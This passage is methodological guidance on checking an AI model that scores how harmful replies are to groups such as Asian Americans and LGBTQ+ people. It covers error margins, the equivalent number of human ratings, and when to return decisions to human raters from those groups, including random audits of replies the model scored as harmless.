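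With 50 replies, these errors are uncertain by roughly 0.03 for Asian Americans and 0.01 for LGBTQ+ people. If the errors are at the upper end of those ranges, the model is as accurate as about two ratings for Asian Americans and nearly six for LGBTQ+ people. Basing the decision on the upper end protects a group from a model that did well by luck.

The developer should also decide in advance when to go back to human raters:

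- If the check shows that the model is worth fewer ratings than the developer can afford, or if nobody has checked it for a group, members of the group should rate the replies.
- If an estimate falls close to the cut-off for "unsafe", members should decide. With a mean squared error of 0.02, the typical error is 0.14, so a cut-off of 0.50 would send them every reply with an estimate between 0.36 and 0.64.
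- If the developer changes the model, the prompt, the language or the type of content, it needs a new sample, as it would after changing human raters.
- Even if nothing has changed, members should regularly rate a few randomly chosen replies, including ones the model scored as harmless. A new slur or a reclaimed word can make old estimates wrong, and checking only the replies the model flagged would never uncover the harm it missed.
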